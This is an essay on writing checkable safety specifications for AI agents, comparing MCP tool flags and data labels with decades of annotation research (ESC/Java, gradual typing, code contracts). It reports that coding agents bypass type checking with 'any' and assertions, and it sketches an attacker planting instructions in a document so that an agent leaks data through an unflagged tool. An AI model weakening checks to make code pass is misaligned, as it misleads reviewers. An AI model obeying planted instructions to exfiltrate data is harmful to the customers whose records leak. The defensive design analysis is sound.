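# Safety specifications for AI agents that developers will actually write

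## What a safety specification is and what it costs to write

A safety specification for an AI agent is a statement of what the agent may or must do, written separately from the agent's code and in a form that a program can check. A rich formal language can express almost any requirement but takes effort to learn, while a true-or-false flag takes seconds to set but expresses very little. The practical question is which statements about an agent's behaviour most developers would write, and what a program could check from them. Software engineers faced a similar question around 2000, when researchers built tools that checked ordinary programs against short formal notes in the code and found that programmers were reluctant to write the notes.

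### Agents, tool calls and MCP servers

At a 2025 developer conference, Hannah Moran of Anthropic defined agents as "models using tools in a loop" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model is a language model, and a tool is an operation it can request, such as reading a file or sending an email.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a loop. An application sends the model a user's message and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The application runs the operation and returns the result, and the model then requests another tool or finishes. The model never runs anything itself, so ordinary code sits between the request and the action and can block the action. A few tools, such as web search, are exceptions for the application's developer because they run on Anthropic's servers, and the application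 usually sees the call only after it has happened.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic created. Before the protocol, every new data source needed its own custom connection, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. Now one server can offer a company's calendar and another its customer database, and any agent platform that supports the protocol can use both. In the protocol's version of 28 July 2026, an example call from the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog contains only the name of a search tool, the search term, and a few lines identifying the software that sent it. The person who writes a server often doesn't know which agents will use it or what other tools those agents will have.

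### One requirement in four forms

Suppose a company's requirement is "do not send customer data outside the company". A developer could write it down in any of these ways.

| Form | What the developer writes | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | The requirement in English, in a text file that the agent reads | That the file contains the sentence; judging whether an action complies takes a person or another model |
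| Flag on a tool | "Reaches outside" on the tool `send_email` | That the agent has a tool through which data could leave |
| Data label | "Customer data, company only" on each customer record | That such data has entered the session and, if the platform carries the label along, where it goes next |
| Formal rule | Once a session has read data labelled "customer", block `send_email` to any address outside the company's domain | Whether each email complies, before the tool sends it |

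The flag and the label are annotations, which are small pieces of specification attached to a single element, in this case a tool or a data source. Neither contains the whole requirement. The flag on `send_email` is the same for a note to a colleague and a note to a stranger, and even the word "outside" is ambiguous. The Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026), whose standard includes such a flag, point out that it could mean outside the corporate network or merely beyond the local machine. A label on a customer record doesn't carry over when the model condenses the record into a paragraph, unless the platform adds one to the paragraph.

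The formal rule comes closest to the requirement, but it depends on the label, and a version covering every tool would also depend on the flags, so a rule language does not remove the need for annotations. Writing the rule also exposes an ambiguity in the English. Read literally, both the English and the formal rule stop a support agent from emailing a customer that customer's own order number. A human reader would allow that email without noticing that they had made an exception.

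A second distinction applies to all four forms. A specification is declared when someone has written it down, and enforced when software outside the model prevents the agent from violating it. In its documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic describes the instruction file CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and advises developers who need to block an action to use a hook, which works regardless of what the model decides. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) lists seven ways to instruct the agent, which carry different levels of authority. The protocol's maintainers likewise warn that a server's author can flag a tool as read-only even if it deletes files, so a guarantee has to come from network controls or from a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the agent can reach. Enforcement also depends on accurate declarations. If the developer has wrongly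 marked an upload tool as internal, the platform can apply the rule correctly and still let the data leave.

Declarations that nobody checks are sometimes wrong. In *Some Usability Hypotheses for Verification*, Pearce recalls using a checker on parts of Java's standard library, where the documentation states which methods accept null, the value that stands for "no object". The documentation was wrong on this point for 83 of 1,101 public methods, or under 8 per cent. Pearce thought the low rate made matters worse because it gave false confidence in the rest.

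### Soundness, false alarms, coverage and defaults

A static analysis examines a program or configuration before it runs, whereas a runtime check, like the formal rule above, tests a condition while the agent works. Suppose an agent can read customer records and has four other tools, and a static analysis is meant to warn about every tool through which data could leave the company. The developer has flagged two of the four tools.

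| Tool | Does it reach outside? | Developer's flag | Result if unflagged tools count as external | Result if unflagged tools count as internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `send_email` | Yes | Yes | Warning | Warning |
| `upload_file` | Yes | None | Warning | Nothing: a missed danger |
| `post_to_wiki` | No | None | Warning: a false alarm | Nothing |
| `make_chart` | No | No | Nothing | Nothing |

Coverage is the share of elements that carry the annotation an analysis needs, here two out of four, or 50 per cent. The default is what the analysis assumes about an unannotated element. An analysis is sound if, given true annotations, it never reports that a property holds when the property can fail. With the cautious default, the analysis in the table is sound but raises a false alarm, a warning about acceptable behaviour. The permissive default produces no false alarm but wrongly allows `upload_file`.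 Annotating the two remaining tools correctly would remove both errors. Because the default determines nearly every result when coverage is low and has no effect when coverage is full, the two have to be judged together.

Making a checker unsound can be a reasonable way to reduce developers' work. *NullAway* (2019) describes a Java checker for null errors that deliberately makes some unsound assumptions so that programmers need fewer annotations. Its evaluation looked at crashes in widely used Android apps built with the tool. Of the remaining null errors, 64 per cent came from unchecked third-party libraries, 17 per cent from code where developers had deliberately suppressed warnings, and 17 per cent from reflection and other ways of changing code after the check. None came from the unsound assumptions in checked code.

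### Why automatic checkers needed annotations

ESC/Java, a checker from Compaq's Systems Research Center, is a well-documented early case of annotations limiting a tool's use. *Extended Static Checking for Java* (Flanagan, Leino and colleagues, 2002) describes how the checker turned each routine into a logical formula and gave it to a theorem prover, which searched for a way the routine could fail. The prover needed no human guidance, but programmers still had to annotate their code.

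Part of the reason is scale. ESC/Java checked one routine at a time because Flanagan and colleagues held that no other kind of checking scales to large programs. When one routine calls another, such a checker uses the second routine's contract instead of its code. The contract states which conditions must hold on entry (preconditions), on exit (postconditions) or always (invariants). Without it, the checker cannot determine whether passing a null argument is safe.

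Other annotations compensate for the limits of provers. In *Improving the Usability of Specification Languages and Methods for Annotation-based Verification*, Beckert, Bormer and Klebanov distinguish requirement annotations, which state what a program must do, from auxiliary annotations, which help the prover show that it does. A program can in theory compute the strongest invariant of any loop, but the resulting arithmetic is too convoluted for existing provers to use, so a person has to write a readable invariant instead. Auxiliary annotations are a natural target for tools that infer annotations, such as Houdini.

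Requirements are harder to automate because they record decisions. One rule in ESC/Java's own source code was to call a certain routine only on streams that the program had already "marked". A reader could not easily have worked this out from the code. With the customer-data requirement, software may guess from a field name that a record concerns a customer, but the company has to decide whether the record may leave the company.

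### The parts of the annotation burden

The annotation burden is the work of learning, writing, correcting and maintaining annotations, including dealing with false alarms. Leino's *Extended Static Checking* gives a similar list from the user's side and adds the time spent waiting for the checker. Programmers first have to learn how to annotate, and Leino thought that a "regrettably large number" of them did not really understand preconditions and invariants. The designers of ESC/Java cut features so that programmers would have less to learn. They dropped a powerful feature for describing data abstractly, which they half-jokingly estimated was about a hundred pages too complicated.

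Flanagan and colleagues wrote specifications as annotations in the code. They needed roughly 40 to 100 annotations per thousand lines, and a programmer could typically annotate 300 to 600 lines of an existing program per hour. At that rate, a 30,000-line program takes 50 to 100 hours. Mark Lillibridge, a member of the team, spent about three weeks on a program of that size and found half a dozen previously unknown errors, which Lillibridge judged not worth the three weeks.

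First drafts of annotations are often wrong, so debugging them adds to the work. Flanagan and colleagues describe checking a 24-line class that stores numbers and removes the smallest. The first run produced five warnings. The user added three annotations: the input is never null, the stored array is never null, and the size is always between zero and the array's length. The two remaining warnings pointed to real mistakes, a loop that started and ended one place too late and a failure when the collection was empty. The first repair of the second mistake broke the new invariant and caused another warning. This case went well, since the work uncovered bugs. For more ambitious proofs, Beckert and colleagues call success on a given run "a desired but rare case". An annotation may contradict the code, be true but too weak for the proof, or mean something other than its author intended. No checker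 can fully rule out the last of these faults.

When a program changes, its annotations have to change with it. Pearce thinks specifications are like any other code in that they contain bugs, vary in readability and need maintenance. For example, a flag that was correct when a tool only saved files locally becomes false once someone adds a sharing feature.

False alarms continue for as long as developers use the checker. ESC/Java's users complained of a heavy annotation burden and of too many warnings about things that were not bugs, particularly in programs with few or no annotations. Newcomers therefore get the most false warnings before they have seen any benefit. Users could bypass some checks, for example with an annotation that made ESC/Java accept a condition without proof. Annotations of that kind made up 11 of every 48, or nearly a quarter, in the checked parts of the web crawler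 Mercator.

Agent developers already have a version of this work. Willison (2025) describes Tim Kellogg's proposal to colour every tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it can take a critical action, so that an agent can avoid mixing the two. Kellogg called the labelling "The Chore" and preferred to automate it.

### When a developer writes an annotation

Leino observed that programmers use type checkers because they perceive the benefit as greater than the effort. With outside pressure added, that becomes a simple decision rule. A developer writes an annotation when

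*b* + *r* > *c*,

where *b* is the benefit to that developer, *r* is any reward for writing the annotation or penalty for leaving it out, and *c* is the annotation burden. All three are quantities as the developer sees them, and a burden that only seems heavy deters people just as well.

Annotations that catch ordinary bugs do tolerably well under this rule because the person who bears *c* also gets *b*. Leino once forgot to read ESC/Java's output and spent more than two hours tracing a crash it had already reported. Safety annotations do worse because most of their benefit goes to others. When the author of an MCP server flags a tool that can send data out, this benefit to others, *e*, goes to companies whose agents use the tool and to the customers whose records stay private. The annotation is worth writing for everyone together whenever *b* + *e* > *c*, but if *b* is close to zero and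 nobody supplies *r*, the author has no reason to write it, however large *e* is.

Platforms can change either term on the left. Anthropic adds to *r* by telling developers who build servers for Claude that all tools must declare two hints about what they do. A cautious default can raise *b*. If a platform asks the user to approve every call to an unflagged tool, a developer who marks a harmless tool as read-only spares users those prompts. But developers have the same incentive to mark a tool as read-only when it isn't, and the incentive exists only where platforms apply the default. The Model Context Protocol maintainers report that platforms vary in how strictly they do so. They also describe developers of autonomous agents who regard confirmation prompts as friction and rely on sandboxes instead. For those developers, *b* may be zero.

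### Measures of cost and benefit

One way to compare specifications across fields is to count the annotations a checker needs per thousand lines of code. ESC/Java needed 94 for its own front end and 48 for Mercator, and Leino estimated that annotations add about 10 per cent more source lines. Annotation density suits agents poorly, because a tool of ten lines and a tool of ten thousand need the same flag. Coverage, the share of elements that are annotated, transfers better if reports state which elements were counted, because the share of servers with at least one flag can be much higher than the share of tools with all of them.

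The number of problems found per annotation measures the benefit relative to the work. At 94 annotations per thousand lines, Lillibridge's 30,000 lines would contain about 2,800 annotations for half a dozen errors, or one error for every 470 annotations. Mercator's developers annotated 7,000 lines in about six hours, which implies about 340 annotations, and Flanagan and colleagues describe one bug they found as a result, a missing null check in code that saved a hash table to disk. Both annotation counts are rough estimates, and counting errors on the day the annotator finishes leaves out those caught later. The team kept running ESC/Java on its front end before every change and caught another half dozen errors, each soon after it was introduced.

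## Gradual typing: checking code that is only partly annotated

ESC/Java gave its worst results on programs with few annotations, and almost every existing program starts out that way. Gradual typing is a way to check programs that are only partly annotated. The annotations are types, which state what kind of value, such as a whole number or a piece of text, a variable can hold or a function can take or return. Java requires types almost everywhere and checks them before the program runs. Python and JavaScript programs were long written without types, so a mismatch showed up only when the program reached it. Programmers can now add types in both languages one function at a time (for JavaScript, by using an extended version called TypeScript). The code written since then shows which annotations programmers write when annotations are optional.

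### How a checker treats a missing type

*Gradual Typing for Functional Languages* (Siek and Taha, 2006) gives every unannotated parameter the type `?`, meaning unknown. A type can also be partly unknown, such as a pair whose first element is a number and whose second could be anything. The checker looks for conflicts between the known parts and ignores the rest.

When code passes a value to a function, a simple conventional checker requires the value's type to equal the type that the function declares. Siek and Taha replaced equality with a looser relation, consistency, written ~. With σ → τ standing for a function that takes a σ and returns a τ, the rules are:

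- τ ~ τ (every type is consistent with itself);
- τ ~ ? and ? ~ τ (every type is consistent with the unknown type);
- σ₁ → σ₂ ~ τ₁ → τ₂ whenever σ₁ ~ τ₁ and σ₂ ~ τ₂ (functions are consistent if their inputs and their results are).

Consistency is not transitive. As *Solver-based Gradual Type Migration* (2021) points out, integers and booleans are both consistent with the unknown type, `?`, but not with each other. If consistency were transitive, every type would be consistent with every other by way of `?`, and the checker could never reject anything. Siek and Taha's first attempt had a similar weakness because it borrowed an older design by Thatte, in which the unknown type sits above all the others and values can move up to it and back down. The checker could then accept a program that passed `true` to a function expecting a number, by moving the value up to the unknown type and down again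 to number.

Consistency determines which programs the checker accepts. Accepted programs can still go wrong, so the compiler also inserts casts. A cast is a runtime check that a value has the required type, and it goes wherever two types are consistent but not identical. In this Python example, the programmer has annotated `double` but not `checkout`:

```python
def double(price: int) -> int:
    return price * 2
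def checkout(amount):
    return double(amount)
checkout("40")
```

Line 5 passes text instead of a whole number. The checker accepts it because the type of `amount` is `?`, and text is consistent with `?`. The checker also accepts the call to `double` on line 4 because `?` is consistent with `int`. Since those two types are not identical, the compiler adds a cast, and line 4 in effect becomes `return double(cast_to_int(amount))`. When the program runs, the cast receives the text "40" and stops the program with an error at line 4. If the programmer annotates `amount` as `int`, the checker rejects line 5 before the program runs, and line 4 no longer needs a cast.

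Siek and Taha proved that in any fully annotated program, the checker catches every type error that a conventional checker would, and the compiler inserts no casts. They also proved that in any partly annotated program, a run that finishes produces either a value of the expected type or a cast error. This offers an alternative to the cautious and permissive defaults for unflagged tools. The checker accepts the unannotated element, and a runtime check then tests the actual value.

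### Sound and optional typing

Python itself inserts no casts. If the five lines above run in ordinary Python, `"40" * 2` repeats the text and `checkout` returns "4040" without an error. *Type Hints in Python Libraries and Frameworks* (Magalhães, Petrillo and Montandon, 2026) gives the reverse case, a function annotated to join two pieces of text but called with the numbers 1 and 2. Any checker warns about the call, but the program still runs and prints 3.

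Siek and Taha note that Gilad Bracha calls such designs optional type systems. Programmers may leave annotations out, and the annotations have no effect on how the program runs. Sound gradual typing guarantees that code declaring an `int` never operates on text, if necessary by stopping the program. Optional typing doesn't guarantee this, because a single unannotated function can let the text through. Many people use "gradual typing" for both. Siek, Vitousek and colleagues complained that the term had come to cover any mixture of static and dynamic typing, and partly blamed the incomplete definition in the 2006 paper.

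TypeScript is also unsound, by design. Its compiler removes the types and produces plain JavaScript, so types aren't checked at run time. UC Santa Cruz OSPO's *Static Python Perf* gives the overhead of runtime checks as a main reason. Python's designers had a further reason to accept unsoundness. bernat.tech's *PyCon US 2026 Typing Summit Recap* (2026) reports a talk by Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, on the founding principle of the type checker mypy, "useful, not perfect". Mypy's original author, Jukka Lehtosalo, was willing to miss some errors where a sound rule would make typical code too complicated or produce too many warnings.

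Jelle Zijlstra gave an example of such a rule at the same event. Suppose a value is either a whole number or a task that the program can wait for. If a test shows that the program can wait for the value, most programmers would expect the checker to rule out the number. A sound checker can't, because someone could define a kind of whole number that the program can also wait for. Although this is unlikely, the checker has to include the possibility in the type it reports, which surprises most users.

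### What runtime checks cost

Takikawa, Feltey and colleagues (2016), in *Is Sound Gradual Typing Dead?*, measured the cost in Typed Racket, a sound language in which programmers add types one module at a time. They took twelve programs, prepared a typed and an untyped version of every module, and timed every combination, because a maintainer might stop at any of them. A program with *n* modules has 2ⁿ combinations, or 65,536 for the largest program in the set. Four of the twelve show the range of results, with running times relative to the untyped program:

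| Program | Modules | Fully typed | Slowest combination | Combinations at most 3 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `lnm` (draws graphs) | 6 | 0.28 | 1.14 | 100% |
| `gregor` (dates and times) | 13 | 1.22 | 4.72 | 69% |
| `suffixtree` (finds shared text) | 6 | 0.72 | 105 | 9% |
| `snake` (a game) | 8 | 0.92 | 122 | 2% |

Full annotation made `suffixtree` faster, but a programmer who added types one module at a time could face severe slowdowns along the way. Typing the module `label` first makes the program 88 times slower. Adding types to `structs` raises the slowdown to 104 times, and typing three more modules leaves it at about 100. The program becomes fast only when the sixth module is typed too.

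The slowdown comes from values that a program can't check just once. *Sound Gradual Typing* (Bauman, Bolz-Tereick and colleagues, 2017) describes a typed module that shares a list of whole numbers with an untyped module, which then stores a piece of text in it. A check when the list is shared couldn't catch this. Typed Racket therefore wraps the list in an object that tests every new item, and each later use of the list goes through the wrapper. Data that crosses between typed and untyped modules several times can collect several wrappers.

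Bauman and colleagues also showed that much of the slowdown was avoidable. They ran the same benchmarks on Pycket, an experimental compiler that optimises a program while it runs, and removed over 90 per cent of the overhead on typical programs. The worst slowdown was just over 10 times, compared with nearly 70 times on an already improved version of Racket. Lu, Greenman and colleagues (2022) report that Instagram's web server handled 3.7 per cent more requests per second at full load after engineers moved heavily used parts of it to Static Python, a sound variant of Python. UC Santa Cruz OSPO doubts this figure because the code is closed and even Instagram could not easily repeat the experiment. *Compiling Gradual Types with Evidence* (2025) still warns that runtime checks can slow programs dramatically.

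This objection is much weaker for agents. Typed Racket's checks can sit inside loops that run millions of times, whereas an agent's tool call has to wait for a model to write the request, which often takes a second or more. A check lasting a few milliseconds would add little to that delay. The worry about false alarms still applies, because an agent that stops for a harmless action wastes a person's time.

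### Which types programmers write

Most Python developers in recent surveys say they use type hints, Python's name for type annotations, but the share varies between surveys. In Meta's *Python Typing Survey 2025* (2025), 86 per cent of 1,241 respondents said they used them "always" or "often", compared with 88 per cent the year before (Meta, 2024). Meta warns that people who like types may be more willing to answer a survey about them. JetBrains' *The State of Django 2026* (2026) covered developers who use the web framework Django, a group less self-selected for an interest in types, and found that 57 per cent used type hints and another 26 per cent planned to.

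The code itself has far fewer annotations than those answers suggest. Magalhães and colleagues examined 152 popular Python libraries and frameworks and found at least one type hint in 91 per cent of them. They then measured coverage, the share of parameters, return values and variables that have a hint. The web framework Flask has hints in 1,011 of 4,614 possible places, or 21.9 per cent. Median coverage was 13.6 per cent, and the highest, for OpenAI's Python library, was 61 per cent.

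Programmers annotate parameters and return values more often than variables. In the 86 libraries with at least 10 per cent coverage, median coverage was 45.8 per cent for parameters, 35.9 per cent for return values and 6.3 per cent for variables. Annotations are mostly at the points where one piece of code calls another, so low overall coverage may hide good coverage of the functions that outsiders use. Magalhães and colleagues did not count those functions separately.

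Inference explains part of the pattern, since a checker can often work out a variable's type from the value the code assigns to it. To test this, Magalhães and colleagues removed annotations one at a time and had the checker Pyright infer each missing type. Of about 3.7 million places, Pyright alone supplied a type for 79.9 per cent, developers alone for 1.7 per cent, both for 12.1 per cent and neither for 6.3 per cent. Pyright could use all the surrounding annotations, so it would do worse on a program with none.

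By these figures, about 88 per cent of the developers' annotations were in places where Pyright could produce a type without them. These annotations can still be useful, because developers also use types to tell other people how to call a function, and they often wrote a simpler type than the one Pyright inferred. Convenience also affects which type people write. Van Rossum observed that they write `list[str]`, a list of text items, when the broader `Sequence[str]` would be more accurate, because the broader type is longer and needs an extra import line.

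Type hints also seem to need little maintenance. Across the libraries' recorded histories, developers never changed or removed 86.6 per cent of them. This may mean that the hints stayed correct, but a wrong hint can also survive for years in a project that doesn't run a checker. Updating types alongside code takes enough work that *Automating Just-In-Time Python Type Annotation Updating* (2026) uses language models to do it.

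Python developers were adding more type annotations over time, and the added types helped to reveal more errors, according to Di Grazia and Pradel's study of 1.4 million annotation changes in 9,655 projects, cited by Magalhães and colleagues. For JavaScript, *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Hassan and Hindle, 2026) cites Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, in which 43.6 per cent of 31,771 respondents named TypeScript as one of their main languages.

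Gao and colleagues, whose estimate Magalhães and colleagues also cite, found that TypeScript and a similar checker called Flow could detect about 15 per cent of real bugs in JavaScript projects. That is a good result for a mostly automatic check that takes little effort, although the other 85 per cent of bugs are left to other methods. The estimate also leaves out a large part of the benefit, because it excludes mistakes that programmers correct within seconds with a checker and never record as bugs.

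Large companies have had to plan how they introduce type checking. Eightfold AI's *From zero to type-safe* describes how the software company added it to more than four million lines of Python that it was releasing daily. The company did not ask every team to annotate everything at once. Engineers used MonkeyType, which proposes types by recording the values a running program handles, and configured mypy to suit the existing code. By the end, type errors blocked a proposed change from merging.

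### Checking only for null

A null checker only checks whether each value could be null, so it can use a default that saves programmers work. NullAway, the Java checker whose unsound shortcuts proved harmless in practice, treats a value in the code it checks as never null unless the programmer marks it `@Nullable`. Programmers therefore annotate only the values that may be null. The Checker Framework, a toolkit for adding such checks to Java, uses the same default for most types in its null checker, but that checker is designed to be sound, so programmers have to give it more information.

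A small default of this kind works only inside the code that the checker examines, which is why most of the null errors left in apps built with NullAway came from third-party libraries. Python programmers have the same problem. When Meta asked what was hardest about types, van Rossum (2026) found that 15 per cent of 819 answers mentioned untyped libraries, compared with 19 per cent for complexity and the effort of learning. Agent developers also depend on components that others wrote, so they will not be able to supply some of the most important annotations themselves.

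### How coding agents use types

Coding agents can write annotations in seconds, which ought to make annotation much less of a burden. But they also often bypass the type checker. In TypeScript, the type `any` turns off checking for a value, much as `?` does in Siek and Taha's system but without the casts. Lee and colleagues compared 545 proposed changes by agents with 269 by people, all involving types. Agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per change, and people 0.24 times. Agents also used more assertions, which make the checker accept without proof that a value has a certain type or is not null.

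Lee and colleagues made this comparison per change, not per line, so the gap would be smaller per line if agents wrote more code in each change. The agents also differed. Cursor added `any` 2.46 times for each time it removed one, while GitHub Copilot removed more than it added. The data is from 2025 and earlier, and newer models may write better types.

Reviewers accepted 45.8 per cent of the agents' changes and 25.3 per cent of the people's, which Lee and colleagues found surprising given the agents' weaker types. They also report that reviewers rejected 42.6 per cent of the agents' changes but only 2.6 per cent of the people's. If both pairs of figures describe the same changes, most of the people's changes had no decision yet. In that case, reviewers accepted about 91 per cent of the people's decided changes and 52 per cent of the agents'. The acceptance rates therefore give little reason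 to think that reviewers prefer the agents' work or overlook its faults.

Existing types can help an agent. Pyrefly's *Type Checking in Agentic Workflows* (2026), by Conner Nilsen of Meta, describes tests of coding agents with and without a type checker. On well-typed code inside Meta, agents with the checker succeeded 83.9 per cent of the time, compared with 79.6 per cent without it, and took 21 per cent fewer steps, according to the bernat.tech recap. On popular open-source projects with few types, the checker made no meaningful difference, and agents often neglected the task to fix type errors in neighbouring code.

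Nilsen attributes the difference to coverage, and the results from the distracted agents support that explanation. But the two tests also used different tasks, models and type checkers, so coverage may not be the whole cause. Agents responded best when the checker ran after every edit and its results arrived as a separate message. When it ran only once, at the end, they never went back to fix anything.

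### Why partial annotation paid

For types, the decision rule *b* + *r* > *c* often holds without any outside reward. Respondents to Meta's survey liked types because their editor could complete names and jump to definitions, the code became easier to read, and they found mistakes earlier. A programmer gets some of these benefits within seconds of writing the first annotation, even if the rest of the program has none. Respondents also valued being able to add types to an existing project gradually.

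Inference reduced *c* and made each annotation more useful. When a programmer declares a parameter's type, the checker can often infer the types of several variables that depend on it, so function boundaries are good places to annotate. An agent's tools are similar boundaries, since each one separates the model from code that acts on the world.

Escape hatches such as `any` kept hard cases from blocking everything else. A programmer who can't express a type writes `any` and moves on. The word stays in the file, where a program can find it, so teams can count its uses, limit them or refuse new ones. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Bogner and Merkel in which projects with fewer uses of `any` had measurably better code, though careful teams may both write better code and use `any` less. These uses also help to locate faults. Jia Chen of Meta formalised a small part of Python and proved that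 every type failure in it traces back to a place where a value of type `Any`, Python's equivalent, enters typed code.

Outside pressure still mattered. Respondents to the Meta survey complained that without enforcement it was harder to persuade colleagues to use types and harder to trust the types they saw. Eightfold added enforcement by blocking changes with type errors, but only after tools had made the first annotations easy to add.

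### Where safety annotations differ

Attackers rarely exploit missing type annotations, but they can exploit missing safety flags, so partial coverage can be worth much less for agents. Suppose an agent has five tools that can send data out, the developer has flagged four, and the platform treats unflagged tools as internal. If an accidental leak is equally likely through any of them, the flags will detect it 80 per cent of the time. But an attacker who can plant instructions in a document that the agent reads will look for the fifth tool, and the flags on the other four then offer no protection. Coverage of 80 per cent would be excellent for a type checker, but with this permissive default it may be worth almost nothing against an attacker who knows about the gap.

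Runtime checks are also harder to build for safety. The cast in the `checkout` example works because Python can detect from the value itself that "40" is text. But a paragraph summarising customer records may have the same words as one summarising a public web page, so a cast can check the source only if the platform has carried a label along with the paragraph.

Finally, optional typing is tolerable partly because the languages have other protection at runtime. Siek and Taha distinguish type errors that a language's runtime system catches from those it doesn't, which can let an attacker overwrite memory. Python and JavaScript catch the errors that would otherwise allow this, even in code without annotations, so a missing annotation usually causes nothing worse than a crash or a wrong result. An agent with an unflagged upload tool has no such protection unless somebody has sandboxed it or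 restricted its network access, and an upload that leaks data will look like a successful one.

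## Contracts in code: what developers write when they may write anything

An ordinary type can require a withdrawal to be a whole number, but it can't require it to be no larger than the account's balance. A contract can require both, along with nearly anything else a programmer can compute. Bertrand Meyer built contracts into Eiffel, a programming language from the mid-1980s, and called the approach design by contract. In the decades since, most of the contracts that programmers have written, in Eiffel and other languages, check only that a value isn't missing.

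### Who is at fault when a contract fails

Contract conditions use the same syntax as a language's ordinary true-or-false tests, so anyone who can write an `if` statement can write one. *Contracts in Practice* (Estler, Furia and colleagues, 2012) explains which code is responsible for each kind of condition. The caller must satisfy a routine's precondition, and the routine must satisfy its own postcondition. A class invariant must hold for every object of the class when the program creates the object and before and after each call from outside, so the class's own routines must maintain it.

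The following example adapts one that Schiller (2014), in *Reducing the Usability Barrier to Specification and Verification*, uses to compare kinds of specification. A programmer in a hurry might write only a null check for a bank withdrawal:

```
withdraw(account, amount)
    requires account != null
```

A fuller contract also says when a withdrawal is allowed and what it does to the balance. The word `old` refers to a value on entry to the routine:

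```
withdraw(account, amount)
    requires account != null
    requires account.is_open
    requires 0 <= amount and amount <= account.balance
    ensures  account.balance = old account.balance - amount
```

Suppose that accounts in the fuller version also have the invariant `balance >= 0`.

| What happens | Null check only | Fuller contract and invariant | Code at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| A caller passes no account | Precondition fails | Precondition fails | The caller |
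| A caller asks for 80 from an account holding 50 | No warning | Precondition fails | The caller |
| `withdraw` deducts 30 twice from a balance of 100 | No warning | Postcondition fails: the balance is 40, not 70 | `withdraw` |
| Another routine charges a fee of 5 to an account holding 3 | No warning | Invariant fails: the balance is −2 | The fee routine |
| `withdraw` also changes the account's owner | No warning | No warning | `withdraw` |

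Even the fuller contract misses the last fault, because it doesn't require everything except the balance to stay the same. Such a requirement is called a frame condition, and programmers rarely write one.

Checking these conditions at run time covers only the runs that happen, while static checking is an attempt to show that they hold in every run. A runtime precondition can stop a withdrawal, but a postcondition fails only after the money has moved. This makes little difference during testing, but a postcondition on an agent's email tool would catch a mistake only after the email had been sent.

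### Mostly null checks

Code Contracts was Microsoft's library for adding contracts to C# and its other .NET languages. Schiller, Donohue, Coward and Ernst analysed the 90 open-source C# projects on Ohloh, a software directory, that used the library. Ohloh listed 44,440 C# projects at the time, so about 0.2 per cent used it.

The 90 projects contained 43,823 conditions in 3.5 million lines of code, or about 12.5 per thousand lines, compared with roughly 40 to 100 for ESC/Java. Of the conditions, 73 per cent checked only that data was present, meaning that a value wasn't null, a piece of text wasn't blank or a list wasn't empty. Preconditions made up 68 per cent of the total, postconditions 26 per cent and invariants 6 per cent. Nearly a fifth of the postconditions repeated the code, for example by stating that a routine returns the field it returns.

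Estler and colleagues studied 21 projects in Eiffel, C# and Java through more than 7,700 revisions. To select projects that used contracts seriously, they required contracts on at least 5 per cent of the code's elements. Even this low threshold excluded most of the Java candidates. Of 44 projects officially using the Java Modeling Language, a contract notation for Java, only 6 had enough contracts and enough recorded revisions.

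In two thirds of these enthusiasts' projects, a third or more of the routines had a precondition or postcondition. Null checks dominated here too, appearing in 80 to 96 per cent of C# preconditions, 88 to 100 per cent of Java ones and 36 to 93 per cent of Eiffel ones, depending on the project. Conditions on every element of a collection, such as "all prices are positive", almost never appeared in preconditions or postconditions.

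Eiffel programmers were also less likely to favour preconditions over postconditions. All six projects that clearly favoured preconditions were in C# or Java, while three of the four that favoured postconditions were in Eiffel. Estler and colleagues suggest that C# and Java programmers wanted an immediate benefit. A precondition spares its author from handling bad input, while a postcondition mostly helps callers and later maintainers.

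The contracts needed little maintenance, since programmers changed the body of a routine far more often than its contract. They also stayed reasonably accurate, because a contract that contradicts the code tends to cause a test failure, and somebody then has to correct one or the other. No such test existed for the Java documentation in which Pearce found 83 errors, and none exists for a safety flag on an agent's tool unless somebody runs the tool and compares what it does with the flag.

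### Offering developers better contracts

Schiller checked whether there was much else worth specifying in these programs by using Daikon, a tool that records values while a program runs and reports conditions that held every time. In four of the projects, 34 to 57 per cent of the inferred conditions, excluding frame conditions, concerned the program's own logic, compared with an average of 22 per cent of developers' contracts across the 90 projects. For the code search engine Sando, for instance, Daikon inferred that an index is either usable or closed, and never both. The comparison somewhat overstates Daikon's advantage, because some of its conditions were accidents of the recorded runs. For example, Schiller ran the news reader Mishra Reader with a single username, so Daikon could infer that the username never changes.

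A developer from Mishra Reader and one from Sando then spent about an hour each going through such suggestions for their own code. They could insert any suggestion with one click. Together they inserted 48 contracts, 36 of which (75 per cent) were null checks. Across the 90 projects, null checks averaged 66 per cent of contracts.

The Mishra Reader developer inserted 13 contracts and rejected 28 suggestions as false. This developer also skipped some true ones, reasoning that contracts belong only on public routines, slow the program down and clutter the code. Learning that the checks could be turned off at run time did not change the developer's mind. The Sando developer inserted 35, including a false one requiring a piece of text to always have the same value. Neither developer began using a kind of contract they had not used before.

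This evidence is weak because it comes from two people using an unfamiliar tool for one hour. But the developers' choices barely changed even when adding an annotation took only one click, which is about as little effort as it can take. They still had to judge whether each condition was true and worth a line in their code. People who review safety rules drafted by a language model will have to make the same judgments.

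### What stronger contracts found

In *What Good Are Strong Specifications?* (2012), Polikarpova, Furia and colleagues measured what programmers miss by stopping at simple contracts. They took 21 classes from EiffelBase, Eiffel's standard library of lists, tables and trees, and replaced the classes' ordinary postconditions and invariants with much fuller ones, leaving nearly all the preconditions alone. They then tested both versions for a total of 1,680 hours with the same automatic tool, which called routines with random inputs and checked the results against the contracts.

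One routine, `merge_right`, inserts one list into another after a marked position. Its original postcondition required the result to have the right length and the mark to stay where it was. With the mark before the first letter, merging "un" into "fold" should give "unfold", but the routine produced "funold". Since "funold" has six letters, the original contract accepted it. The new postcondition specified the exact resulting sequence, and testing exposed the fault.

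| | Ordinary contracts | Strong contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults found | 48 | 103 |
| Faults found with this version only | 7 | 62 |
| Mistakes found in the contracts themselves | 15 | 0 |
| Size of contracts relative to code | 0.20 | 0.46 |

Eiffel's developers confirmed 107 of the 110 distinct faults. Eleven of the faults were found using conditions that a tool generated from short notes, such as a list of what a routine may change. These notes supply the frame condition missing from the withdrawal example.

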